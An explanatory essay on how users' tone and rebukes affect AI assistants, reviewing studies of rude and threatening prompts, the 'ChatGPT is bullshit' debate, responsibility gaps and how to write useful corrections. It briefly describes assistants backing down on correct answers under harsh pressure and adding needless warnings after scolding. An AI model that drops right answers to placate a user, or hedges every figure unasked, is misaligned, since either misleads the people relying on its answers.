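Some users believe that assistants work better when abused, and a small experiment seemed to support them. For *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT to help write 50 multiple-choice questions and gave each one five openings. The politest began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rudest with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 80.8% with the very polite openings and 84.8%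 with the very rude ones.

On a set of 50 questions, a difference of four percentage points is two questions. The difference passed the researchers' statistical tests, but those tests compared repeated runs of the same questions. They show that the difference was fairly stable on this set, but give little evidence of whether it would appear on others.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, then repeated the 50-question test and added 570 questions from a standard exam for language models. They also added openings that threatened the model, for example by saying that they would destroy it if it got the question wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

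| Test | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 84.8 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, 50 questions, 2026 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 82.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, 570 questions | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 570 questions | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 570 questions | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano, 570 questions | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

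GPT-4o's advantage from rudeness shrank to 0.4 points in the repeat and 0.2 points on the larger set. Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points over neutral wording but lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's by 11. Extreme flattery also lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score, to 60.5%. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone changes how much reasoning a model does before it answers, but they call this speculative.

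Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested three other models on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Of their 54 comparisons between tones within single subjects, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. In three of the four, the very rude wording lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.2 points. Most of the differences lost significance when the researchers pooled the subjects.

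Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect of tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 88.6% with flattery and 88.5% with very polite wording, but its ten runs with that polite wording ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%. All these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so newer ones may respond differently.

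The experiments also tested rude questions rather than rebukes, because the insult came before the model had answered anything. A real rebuke follows an error and often contains information, which makes it easy to credit the wrong ingredient. A user may politely ask "Are you sure?", get £80 again, lose patience and type "It's £84, you useless machine". If the assistant then gives £84, the figure probably did more than the insult. To separate the two, an experimenter would send four versions of the objection:

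| | No new information | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite** | "I'm afraid that isn't right." | "I'm afraid that isn't right. It has been £84 since April." |
| **Harsh** | "That's wrong, you useless machine." | "That's wrong, you useless machine. It has been £84 since April." |

The difference between the columns shows the effect of the information, and the difference between the rows shows the effect of the tone. The experimenter would also have to raise matching objections to right answers, since a harsh tone might just make the assistant back down more often. Until someone reports such a test, there is little reason to be rude. Dobariya and Kumar advise against it, partly because demeaning language could encourage harmful communication habits.

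### Indifference to truth, and responding to reasons

If an assistant doesn't care whether its statements are true, scolding it for a falsehood may rest on a mistake about what it is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's falsehoods are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who must track the truth to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care about it. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the bullshitter misleads people about "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

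This definition seems to require intentions, which ChatGPT may not have. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are more confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) reply that the term should describe the quality of the output instead of a supposed attitude behind it. On their approach, a reader can call an answer bullshit without deciding whether a machine can be indifferent.

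Anthropic's research complicates the claim of indifference. Claude has a circuit, active by default, that makes it say it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other activity in the model switches that circuit off. When researchers switched it off for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, Claude said that he plays chess. Claude can make the same kind of error without intervention if it recognizes a name but has no facts about the person.

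Claude's answers depend partly on an internal signal of whether it has relevant knowledge. Developers can also train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a signal of familiarity is not a concern for truth, and that the developer, not the model, cares about accuracy in training.

Others would say that an assistant understands a correction if it responds correctly to reasons. Suppose an assistant adopts £84 when the official page supports it, keeps £84 when a user produces last year's letter, and corrects the yearly total without being asked to. It is hard to say what more it would need to understand about the correction. Researchers can use the repair rate and the false reversal rate to test whether an assistant meets this standard. Current assistants meet it unevenly, and the chemistry model hardly met it at all.

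But the standard covers only the factual part of a rebuke. An adviser who corrected the figure but saw nothing wrong with spoiling the client's budget would have missed the point of "You should have checked". An assistant can write a sympathetic paragraph about the budget, but it learned from many such paragraphs written by people, so this is weak evidence that it grasps the harm. Anthropic says its introspection results don't show whether Claude is conscious, and philosophers disagree about how much introspection has to do with consciousness.

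Whether an assistant can understand a rebuke remains an open question. A user who wants the right figure doesn't need to settle it, because they can check the answers for accuracy. It matters more to someone who wants the assistant to recognize that it did something wrong. An apology from the assistant may give that person some comfort, but they have no good reason to treat it as an admission of fault.

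### Who should answer for the error?

If blaming the assistant makes little sense, someone else may deserve the blame, but Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that sometimes nobody does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may follow rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine.

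Critics dispute that the gap is inevitable. Deborah Johnson, in "Technology with No Human Responsibility?" (2015), argues that it depends on how people assign responsibility, which they can change. Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) argues that our existing practices are flexible enough to deal with such machines.

Matthias's argument also fits a typical AI assistant less well than a machine that keeps learning as people use it. An assistant's weights stay fixed between releases, so the developer can test the same version that the public will get. The developer can't foresee that the model will tell a particular person £80, but it can measure how often the model gives outdated rates and decide whether to release it. We likewise expect a car maker to test its brakes even though it can't predict which driver's will fail.

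The answer then depends on who could reasonably have prevented the error:

- **The developer** should answer for a model that states old figures as current ones, and for ignoring well-founded complaints about it.
- **The operator** should answer for an outdated table in its instructions, or for offering benefits advice with no access to current rates.
- **The user** should answer for saving a wrong figure as a note, or for printing an unchecked answer in a leaflet for other people.

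Several parties may share responsibility for one error. The user's share is smaller when the assistant sounded certain. The party at fault may not be the one who has to act. If a website published the wrong rate, blocking the page may be the operator's fastest way to fix its own product. Legal liability is a separate question, which courts can decide without a theory of machine understanding, as the Munich court did in the case about Google's AI summaries.

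### Turning a rebuke into usable feedback

Suppose an angry user types, "Wrong AGAIN! You're useless. I planned my whole budget around that." A more useful version would contain four things:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The false claim | "You said the weekly allowance is £80." |
| The evidence | "This year's rates page on gov.uk, which I opened today, gives a different figure." |
| The correct claim | "It has been £84 since April. Please redo the yearly total." |
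| The confidence warranted | "You can state £84 firmly for this year. I don't know next year's rate, so say that it may change in April." |

The evidence lets the assistant, or a person who later reads the complaint, check whether the user is right. It may also show that the user is mistaken. For example, someone who writes "My letter from March last year says £80" has given the date that shows why the letter no longer applies.

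The last part is easy to leave out, but without it the assistant may become overcautious or overconfident. After a bare "Wrong again", it might add warnings to every figure, even the ones it had right. After "It's £84", it might present the rate as permanent. A user who doesn't know the correct figure can leave out the third part and write, "I don't know the current rate. Please find it on gov.uk and give me the date of the page."

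Stating the false claim only once is probably best, because small models tended to copy failed commands that stayed in their context. That finding may not apply to facts or to larger assistants. If the assistant keeps repeating £80, the user can start a new conversation with the correct rate and its source.

The sentence about the budget does little to improve the assistant's next answer, but it belongs in a complaint to the charity or company that runs the product. Staff can use it to see how much harm the error did and decide what to fix first. They can also understand "You should have checked", and they owe the user a reply.
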